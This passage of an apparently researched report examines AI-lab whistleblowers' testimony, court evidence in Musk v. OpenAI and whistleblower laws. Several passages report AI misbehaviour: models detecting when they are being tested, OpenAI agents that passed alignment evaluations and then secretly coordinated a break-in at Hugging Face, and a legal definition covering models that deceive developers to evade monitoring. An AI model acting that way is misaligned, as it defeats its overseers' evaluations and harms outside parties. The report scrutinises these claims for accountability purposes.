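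Coxon deserves credit for saying so. This was also the interview's most important contribution, because it helped readers interpret his accusation. A person writing a resignation post has little reason to list the bad things they didn't see, but they are more likely to mention them in an interview.

He also told Axios that models now detect when researchers are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He did not say which models or which tests, but outside researchers can look for the same behaviour in models they have access to. He said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. This was his impression of the atmosphere, and a colleague could just as sincerely have the opposite one.

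### Coxon's testimony

In the thread, Coxon had mostly reported what AI developers believed could happen. He gave the council his own forecast, "more likely than not", which was clearer and gloomier.

In Gioino's account, Coxon gave the council one fact from inside Anthropic. He said that by the end of his time there he was working to "automate" himself, and that AI was nearly capable of it. His managers could confirm what his job had been, and his account gave the council a concrete example of a lab using AI to build better AI. It would have been even more useful if he had said which parts of his work a model could already do and which it kept getting wrong.

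He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it carefully. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Axios interview a month earlier, in which Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. If engineers there were approving important code without reading it properly, that looks like a lapse in oversight. He may not have counted ordinary code review as a safety measure, he may have meant OpenAI or the industry generally, or he may have come to judge the same habits more harshly after leaving.

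The rest of his testimony to the council concerned culture and remedies. He said the companies had a startup mindset, "move fast, break things, fix them later", which was fine for a photo-sharing app but not for the most powerful technology ever built. According to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), he acknowledged that AI could bring tremendous benefits but said that things were likely to spiral out of control without transparency and safeguards. This partly answered Forlini's complaint. Between September and October, though, Coxon added far more forecasts and remedies to his account than facts from inside the labs.

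### Kokotajlo in New York

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two and a half years before the hearing and now ran the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He testified more as an expert than as an eyewitness. He argued that the labs were already bad at noticing when a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and that they would soon get worse. He said the field was "more like psychology than engineering" because companies train these systems instead of designing them part by part. A lab might therefore believe it had solved a problem when it had only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later".

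Kokotajlo's example was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said the agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and still coordinated in secret, and that OpenAI took days to find out. The example supports his argument well, because if the agents passed their tests and then attacked another company, the tests missed something important. But Kokotajlo had left OpenAI long before the break-in, and the council could have raised the same points with OpenAI's own witness, who was also due to testify that day.

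His 2024 interviews contained more inside information than his later testimony, which isn't surprising, since he had no new access to OpenAI after he resigned.

### Turner and the Pentagon deal

Alex Turner started criticising Google's Pentagon deal before he left the company. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that in late April 2026 Google agreed to make its Gemini model available to the Pentagon for "all lawful use", including in classified settings. Turner, still a research scientist at Google DeepMind, posted that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He evidently didn't need a release or a new law to criticise his employer's contract.

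Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June and published a long essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), in July. He wrote that his campaign began in January, after federal agents killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department involved. The campaign grew into an attempt to stop Google from providing its AI to the Pentagon without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

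The essay was the most detailed first statement by any of the four witnesses. It gave dates for the main events and reproduced the email Turner had sent to the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, none of whom replied. It also quoted a message he posted in an internal channel on 26 February and reported that it received over 125 heart reactions. Google could check all of this in minutes. Outsiders could check other parts, such as a question Turner had asked the AI researcher Stuart Russell at a conference in Paris, because the essay linked to a video of the exchange.

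Much of Turner's case against Google's leaders also rested on public documents, which readers can check without relying on his word. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, his shorter essay for Transformer, quotes the 2018 pledge in which Google DeepMind promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, also signed it. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from Google's AI principles, and afterwards he told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles".

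Turner was less convincing about what happened in private. He had lunch with Dean and wanted him to threaten to resign over the deal. Turner guessed that Dean never did, because Turner thought such a threat would have led to at least some binding limits in the contract. But Dean could have made the threat and lost the argument. Dean left Google later that summer to found a startup. Turner added a note to the essay welcoming this, but pointed out that no public information connected the departure with the Pentagon.

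Turner also explained that he had left things out because of his own standards for treating people fairly, whereas someone reading a resignation statement might attribute a missing quotation to a confidentiality agreement. He would not quote anyone's private words without permission, and he described private conversations as little as possible, although this meant cutting material that would have helped his case. He advised readers to discount the descriptions he did include because they could not verify them.

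### What happened to the 25 pages

Turner's story centers on a 25-page proposal he sent to Hassabis, containing contract terms that Google could have offered the Pentagon instead. He told the story in the long essay, the shorter one and the thread announcing his resignation essay, which he published as turntrout, also under the title *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He then told it again to the council, and the versions differ slightly.

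| Version | Who was supposed to evaluate the proposal | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Opening summary of the long essay, July 2026 | Senior policy staff, to whom Hassabis passed it | It was left to "wilt unattended" until Google signed |
| Thread announcing the essay | Two senior policy staff, to whom Hassabis told Turner to send it | They let it "wilt unattended" |
| Shorter essay for Transformer | Senior policy staff, to whom Hassabis passed it | Junior staff gave it an initial review, and the senior staff never replied |
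| Testimony, October 2026 | Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, to whom Hassabis passed it | They "never finished evaluating it" before Google signed |

The most useful detail the testimony added to the thread and the shorter essay was the names Dafoe and Larter, because outsiders now know whom to ask about the proposal. The two could say whether they received it, how far they got with it and whether anyone told them to stop.

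The differences between the versions are small but matter a little. If junior staff reviewed the proposal, Google did not entirely ignore it, and the shorter essay is fairer to Google on this point than the thread. Whether Hassabis forwarded the document or told Turner to send it makes no difference to the argument, but the emails would show which is right. People tend to simplify a story when they retell it, and Turner's accounts are still much more consistent than most people's would be after several months.

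Even if every detail is correct, the episode is weaker evidence than Turner wants it to be. He was a research scientist offering unsolicited contract terms, and Google's negotiators may have considered other safeguards that he never heard about. Turner acknowledged that Hassabis's presence might have averted something worse. But the reported terms support his main complaint. According to Axios, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI said it had kept "full discretion" over its own.

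Turner described the contract more loosely in New York than he had in April. He told the council that the deal came "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying", whereas his April post had said that it contained aspirational language with no legal force. The spoken version is easier to follow but slightly less accurate, because the aspirational language is still in the contract, even if nobody can enforce it.

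He also told the council that he had "felt ashamed of Demis and of working at Google", and criticised Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded oversight body. His estimate of a one in three chance of an AI takeover has little to do with the Pentagon contract, which he knew about first-hand. The written accounts are a better source than the testimony on what happened inside Google.

### What the hearings did to the accounts

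Saunders's opening statement to the Senate was about 700 words long, and the sentence about stealing GPT-4 was about 40. He had to introduce himself, explain AGI, describe the risks and ask for legislation in the few minutes a witness usually gets. A prepared statement lets a witness choose facts carefully, which helps accuracy, but it favours one memorable example over a full history. Saunders would have needed a longer written submission, or a question from a senator, to describe each security weakness with its date.

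The New York hearing was much longer but very crowded. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) lists 106 speakers and 830 turns of speech over ten hours and eight minutes, an average of about 44 seconds a turn and less than six minutes a speaker. The main witnesses surely got more time than that, but the format is still poor for questioning one person about a complicated story. By contrast, lawyers in a federal civil case can normally question a single witness for up to seven hours.

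The people running both hearings also supported the witnesses. Before the New York hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard". This support probably made it easier for the witnesses to talk, but it gave council members less reason to ask Coxon which company had stopped checking its code, or to ask Turner which limits on weapons the contract did mention.

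Menin was tougher on the companies. She asked the representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", and none of them could give a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

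The council had no way to check a percentage, but it could have followed up on Dwyer's statement to Menin that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that the models will stay under human control. Council members could have asked whether they could see such a case for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, whether OpenAI had written one at all, and who had approved it.

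## What court filings and sworn evidence added

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, lawyers could question one witness for hours and use the company's internal documents. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning it into a moneymaking business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted damages for OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman's removal from the board, according to OPB. Safety practices mattered to the case because Musk's side argued that safety was part of the charity's mission, so a skipped safety review was evidence that OpenAI had abandoned that mission.

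Musk lost on 18 May 2026 because he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so the jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to Fortune (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding on the deadline, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach or whether Musk's own attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. The safety evidence therefore has to be judged witness by witness.

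### The brief the judge turned away

On 11 April 2025, a year before the trial, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge to consider an amicus brief supporting Musk's central complaint. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that most of them had worked in AI safety or policy. The twelve included Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright, who had all spoken publicly before, and Rosie Campbell, who later testified at the trial. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had also represented the organisers of "A Right to Warn", filed the brief.

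The most useful facts in the filing were about recruitment. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, the group said OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to attract people who worried about AI safety. Some had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI ethical. Old offer letters and recruiting emails could support this, though they wouldn't show why someone chose one job over another.

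The group also relied on OpenAI's charter, in which the company had promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. They argued that a company controlled by shareholders could no longer credibly promise this, because shareholders would want it to race ahead. Anyone who had read the charter could have made the same argument, but former employees could add that they had taken the promise seriously when they joined.

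Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, attached a three-page declaration about the exit agreements and Altman's claim that he hadn't known they threatened people's equity. Markov wrote that these events had led him to believe Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees. He suspected that Altman was also lying to them about other things, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter, which he called a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic talent.

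Markov made his declaration under penalty of perjury, but it added mainly his own conclusion from documents with Altman's signature, which had already been public for almost a year. He could be sincere in that conclusion and still be wrong. The declaration is better evidence of how the exit agreements destroyed his trust than of what Altman knew.

Markov worked for a competitor, which gave him a possible motive to attack OpenAI. But he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and was about keeping the nonprofit in control.

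OpenAI said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which pursues a social purpose as well as profit. It did not directly address what Markov had written about Altman. It pointed out that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, had the same structure. That was a fair point about corporate form, but the former employees were worried that the nonprofit would lose control, which could happen even if it continued to exist. OpenAI completed its conversion that October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

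The judge refused to accept the brief. She was deciding legal questions at that stage and said the brief's factual assertions did not help with them. Those same assertions make the brief interesting to anyone studying what former staff disclosed. Facts normally enter a trial through witnesses whom the other side can question, and of the twelve, only Campbell is known to have given evidence that way.

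### Sutskever's memo

In his May 2024 farewell, Ilya Sutskever expressed confidence in OpenAI. Lawyers questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that before the board fired Altman in November 2023, he had sent a 52-page memo to its independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another.

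Sutskever had thought the directors should fire Altman and had been considering his removal for at least a year. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He said he did not send it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions with the directors "disappear".

Sutskever wrote his farewell half a year after the memo, so it was not necessarily insincere. He may have regained some confidence by May 2024, or he may have been polite. He may also have been keeping to the mutual non-disparagement agreement that Piper said he had. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, later asked why he had left, Sutskever said he'd had "a big new vision" that was more suitable for a new company. So even under oath, he did not blame Altman or OpenAI's safety practices for his departure.

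OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo and asked where its accusations had come from. In most of the answers, the source was Mira Murati, then the company's technology chief.

| Accusation in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Did he check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run | He was one of the two people involved | He knew what Altman had told him |
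| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about the Deployment Safety Board | Screenshots from Murati | He did not ask Kwon |
| Altman's previous employer, the startup investor Y Combinator, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | He did not ask Lightcap |
| Brockman was "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |

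Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to check with the people he named, and that he had fully believed Murati. Only the accusation involving Kwon was directly about safety. It concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. When Eddy asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed a review, Sutskever answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

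He did not withdraw the accusation. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned how important first-hand knowledge was. This added detail was unusual because it made his account both more specific and less persuasive.

Murati knew some of the episodes first-hand, and the jury heard her recorded testimony. She said she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times. McCauley also testified that Altman had been dishonest, and said Sutskever had emailed her dozens of pages of examples. Murati, Sutskever and McCauley were partly relying on the same screenshots, although McCauley also had her own dealings with Altman on the board. A juror could easily have missed this overlap and counted them as three separate witnesses to the same pattern.

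Altman testified the following week that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

Sutskever was a much better witness to the weekend after Altman's dismissal. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI's board had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He had been on a call about it with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, and everyone else on the call could confirm or dispute his account. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive. The merger did not go ahead because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

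At the trial on 11 May 2026, Sutskever again confirmed that he had written the memo. According to Fortune (2026), he said he had later signed the staff letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. His finances gave him little reason to exaggerate OpenAI's faults, because he still held a stake that had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

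### Campbell on the stand

Rosie Campbell announced her resignation on OpenAI's internal Slack in late 2024, then posted the message on her Substack. Futurism quoted her as saying she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts" of roughly the past year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She linked her departure to Miles Brundage's exit and the closure of the AGI Readiness team. She also asked colleagues to take seriously the possibility that OpenAI's approach to safety would not be enough for much more powerful systems. The closure of her team was public, but she did not specify the other shifts.

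Musk's lawyers called Campbell to testify on 7 May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return did not have the same safety experience as the ones they replaced. When OpenAI closed her team, its members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* added that, by her account, about half the team left OpenAI instead of taking another job there.

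The share of the team that left and the directors' experience can both be checked. The move from research to products is harder to verify, though headcounts and budgets would help. All of this is consistent with the 2024 message, and none of it sounds like something a contract would have kept her from mentioning. She may simply have thought that her colleagues, who read the message first, already knew what she meant.

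Campbell's most specific claim was that Microsoft had used GPT-4 in India before the safety board reviewed it. This can't have been one of the shifts she mentioned in her message, because the test took place in 2022 and she was writing about the past year or so.

Under cross-examination, Campbell acknowledged that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AGI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The Mendocino Voice reported that she said computing power was needed for commercial products but was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her resignation message suggests how to reconcile these seemingly contradictory statements. In it, she reminded colleagues that the mission was not simply to build AGI but to ensure that it benefits humanity. Some of the work on that might not require huge amounts of computing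 power.

OpenAI's lawyers also got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. This was awkward for Musk, who presented himself in the case as a defender of OpenAI's safety mission. But the concession did not weaken her account of what had happened at OpenAI, because a company can be safer than xAI and still ignore its own rules. By calling her opinion "speculative", she also made clear that she was not offering evidence about xAI.

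Although Campbell testified for Musk, she had signed the 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return. She explained that she had feared OpenAI would fall apart without Altman and that its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman fired days earlier, gave a similar reason for signing. At least two signatories were therefore trying to save the company, though the letter looked at the time like a near-unanimous vote of confidence in Altman.

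Most people know Campbell's testimony only through reporters' summaries, which are not sworn and can contain mistakes. For example, The Mendocino Voice wrote that she learned at the end of 2024 that both AGI Readiness and Superalignment would be disbanded, but OpenAI had already disbanded Superalignment in May 2024. Either Campbell or the reporter may have mixed up the dates, and a court transcript would show which.

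### GPT-4 in India

The Indian test had been partly public since February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was making headlines for its strange behaviour towards users. Ben Schmidt, who worked at the information-mapping firm Nomic, found a complaint on Microsoft's website, apparently from the previous November, that seemed to describe the same problems. Fortune (2023) reported that it looked to him as though Microsoft had tried the chatbot in India and Indonesia before launching it in the US. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially revealing the Indian test.

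In his June 2024 interview, Kokotajlo said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He also said he had been told that Microsoft had not obtained the Deployment Safety Board's approval for this test. In the version the NZ Herald published, he added that the board found out through reports of Bing acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

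Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, flatly denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor" of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft already had a review process that it could have skipped at the time of the Indian test in 2022, even if the board did not yet exist or may have had a different name. In a 2023 document for the UK government, Microsoft had written that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and that it had applied them to GPT-4.

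Microsoft later reversed itself and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. This confirmation is stronger evidence than sworn testimony from Kokotajlo would have been, because Microsoft knew which model it had used and had no reason to invent an embarrassing fact. Kokotajlo was right about the model, though he had relied on what colleagues told him.

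In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a fuller account in the *New Yorker*, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton said the breach had been "kind of completely ignored", which supports Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing.

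This account put more of the blame on Microsoft and raised a new question about whether Altman had withheld information from the board. Madhyamam, summarising the account, wrote that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the deployment at the time. If Altman still didn't know when the board met, he could not have told it. Windows Central, summarising another press report, wrote that Altman attended but "still didn't share the information", which implies that he had it. The date of the meeting and a dated message telling Altman about the test would show whether he had withheld anything.

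The jury saw parts of McCauley's recorded deposition on the day Campbell testified. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety board review before its launch in India. But OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, so it cannot have been the model Microsoft used in the 2022 Bing test. McCauley or the reporter seems to have merged two stories.

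The two stories involve different accusations. In India, Microsoft allegedly skipped a review, and Altman at worst failed to tell his board about it. In the GPT-4 Turbo episode, Altman allegedly lied to a colleague about whether OpenAI's own product needed a review. Combining them suggests that Altman lied to get GPT-4 into India without a review, which neither Kokotajlo nor Campbell alleged. Kwon and Murati could best confirm what Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo.

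Campbell's testimony matched Kokotajlo's account on the model, the search engine, the country and the missing review. TechCrunch did not report how she knew these details. She had worked at OpenAI since 2021, but her sworn testimony could still have relied on what colleagues told her. Her main addition was her assessment of how serious the incident was. She said that the model itself had not presented a huge risk, which someone trying to damage OpenAI might have left out, and that she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

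TechCrunch also wrote that the deployment in India was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman. The deployment therefore matters to the question of the board's trust in him as well as to safety, but its role in the firing doesn't make the model more dangerous than Campbell said it was. The safety board's own records would still be the best evidence of when it reviewed GPT-4 and what it did once it learned about the test.

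### What the lawyers drew out

Before a civil trial in a US federal court, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena documents and testimony from people who are not parties to the case. A private promise not to criticise a company generally does not excuse a witness from answering truthfully. The lawyers could therefore question Sutskever about Altman even if the two still had a mutual non-disparagement agreement.

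Documents made up for much of what witnesses had forgotten. Sutskever could not remember exactly what D'Angelo had said to prompt the memo, and was not sure in which month he had left OpenAI. But Molo had the memo and could read out the line about lying, then ask whether that had been Sutskever's view. Sutskever said, "Correct." Denying it would have been pointless and could have exposed him to penalties for perjury.

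Perjury rules are less effective when no document exists, because a witness can safely answer "I don't remember" unless someone can prove that they do. The rules also give witnesses a reason to be cautious, which may be why Sutskever was careful to say which of his beliefs had come from Murati. People rarely explain in a resignation post how they know each thing they mention.

Sutskever had written a second critical memo, about Brockman, and his lawyers had a copy. At the end of the deposition, Molo complained that they had not handed it over. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, replied that Molo's team had known about the memo for some time and had never asked for it. She also told Sutskever not to reveal the value of his OpenAI equity. Federal rules allow a lawyer to block an answer in a deposition only for narrow reasons, such as protecting confidential legal advice, but Molo would have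 had to go back to the court to make Sutskever answer.

Eddy objected that many of the documents Molo's side had shown Sutskever already had passages highlighted, while the other lawyers in the room had received clean copies. Molo agreed that the highlighting was not part of the originals. A witness reading a marked page will probably concentrate on the marked lines and may miss nearby text that puts them in context.

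Expert testimony could be even more misleading to casual followers of the trial. Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour for his opinion on how nonprofits should be run. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His view of what boards should do is sensible, but he was not in a position to know whether Altman had acted this way, and he didn't claim to.

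OpenAI's lawyers may also have preferred to avoid some subjects. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that nobody had yet mentioned the racist messages and sexual images produced by Grok, xAI's chatbot. It suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft might be saving this for later or avoiding the legally murky subject of chatbot behaviour. Asking Campbell for her opinion of xAI was a less risky way to make a similar point.

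A better way to judge OpenAI's safety practices would have been to ask how many models it released during Campbell's time there and how many passed their reviews before release. But the answer could have hurt either side's case, since a good record would have made the Indian test look like an exception and a bad one would have damaged OpenAI. A single vivid failure was more useful to Musk's lawyers, while OpenAI's lawyers benefited more from a comparison with xAI.

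A direct question about why someone left did not always produce a full explanation. After Sutskever gave his one-sentence answer about a new vision, Molo next asked whether he had owned equity in OpenAI, rather than whether the episodes in the memo had influenced his decision to leave or whether he had trusted Altman again by May 2024.

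## What whistleblower laws protect, and since when

Witnesses in *Musk v. OpenAI* had to answer the lawyers' questions, so OpenAI could hardly accuse them of breaking a promise not to talk. People who volunteer the same information lack that protection and depend on whistleblower laws. In the US, the main laws and bills that might apply to AI researchers protect reports to managers and authorities, but none protects a private-sector employee who tells the public, whether in a post, an interview or an essay. EU law sometimes protects public disclosures, mostly when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is urgent.

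It matters whether a law covers former employees, because a company could still sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement or keep them out of share sales.

| Law or bill | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone with information | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | SEC action against the company | Since 2011 |
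| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of law | Government agencies, public bodies holding hearings, managers | Damages, court orders, a penalty of up to $10,000 | Before 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for certain safety risks, with no mention of former staff | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Court orders, legal fees | Since 1 January 2026 |
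| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty | Since 2022 in its present form |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors and others | Breaches of certain EU laws | Employers, authorities and sometimes the public | Immunity from some lawsuits, penalties under national law | For the AI Act, since 2 August 2026 |
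| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, mishandled dangers | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay | Not law |

### American law before 2026

Until 2026 the US had no whistleblower law specifically for people inside AI companies. They had to rely on laws meant for other industries and offences. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, which was little help to staff at a private company like OpenAI.

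Protection under that Act has depended heavily on definitions. The Labor Department's narrow reading of the Act led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Many failed because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, and Congress had to amend the Act to include subsidiaries.

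The SEC's Rule 21F-17, by contrast, deals with the contract itself. It forbids companies to impede people who want to report to the SEC, and a company can break it with a badly worded agreement even if the agreement deterred nobody. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements was based on this kind of rule. But the rule covers only possible breaches of securities law, so a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous would need to connect the danger to something like misleading investors.

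The biggest gap in protection concerned conduct that was dangerous but legal. California's general whistleblower law (reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024) protects employees in any industry who report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague who can correct the problem. It also covers testimony before a public body holding a hearing. But in every case, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach of the law.

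No AI law required OpenAI to give Superalignment 20% of its computing power, or Microsoft to wait for the Deployment Safety Board before testing GPT-4 in India. An employee who told a state agency that either company had failed to do so would probably have been reporting only a broken promise. Federal government employees had broader protection, because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

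### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and its whistleblower chapter took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who makes certain reports, or adopt or enforce a contract that prevents those reports. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't lawfully stop a covered employee from taking inside information to the Attorney General.

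A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, concluded that the term probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. But a court could limit it to a few members of the safety team. The law leaves out contractors, whom labs often hire to test their models.

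Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

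Few people can tell whether a new kind of failure would hurt 40 people or 60. LawAI worried that the high threshold would discourage reports, and pointed out that attacks directed by a human don't count, however large. Zoë Hitzig's objection to advertising in ChatGPT would not meet the definition. Alex Turner's objection to Google's Pentagon deal probably wouldn't either, because it excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

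SB 53 may prove more useful for reporting broken promises. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Any employee, whether or not SB 53 covers them, can report a breach under California's older law. Jacob Hilton complained in 2024 that outsiders could not tell whether AI companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. If a company now skips a safety review that its framework requires before launch, an employee can tell the Attorney General with legal protection, but can't safely tell a newspaper.

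An employee who sues for retaliation must show that their report was a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Courts can also order temporary relief while the case continues, which could matter more to a dismissed researcher than winning years later.

The prospect of a lawsuit deters retaliation more than the state's own penalty does. That penalty is only $10,000, which a company at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in within eleven minutes. Other violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million.

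SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI thought the term might exclude members of Congress. The law also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of these reports. A researcher could therefore report dates and documents under SB 53, and the public might see only a count of reports.

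### European law and the AI Office

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects a much wider group, explicitly including former employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees and job applicants. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives from retaliation, which LawAI thought would be valuable in the San Francisco Bay Area, where partners often both work in AI.

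The directive covers breaches of EU law in certain areas, and a "breach" can include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without strictly being illegal. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the directive did not automatically apply to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, until 2 August 2026. Before then, a person could rely on it only if the problem also involved an area such as product safety, privacy or information security.

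The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its reporting channel before that protection began, so early users had to depend mainly on confidentiality. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox that lets people report anonymously, upload documents and answer follow-up questions. It is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of these models. The Office should report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

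A researcher in San Francisco can presumably use the channel, but the directive may not help them get their job back, because it works through the national laws of EU countries, which have limited power over a Californian employer. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported a similar point from Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders. He noted that American regulators also accept tips from abroad, though they have little power to protect the people who send them.

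Article 15 of the directive allows a person to disclose a breach publicly in two situations. The first is when they have already reported it to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or up to six in some cases. The second is when they have reasonable grounds to think that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or be pointless. Someone who meets these conditions is not liable for breaking a promise of secrecy if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

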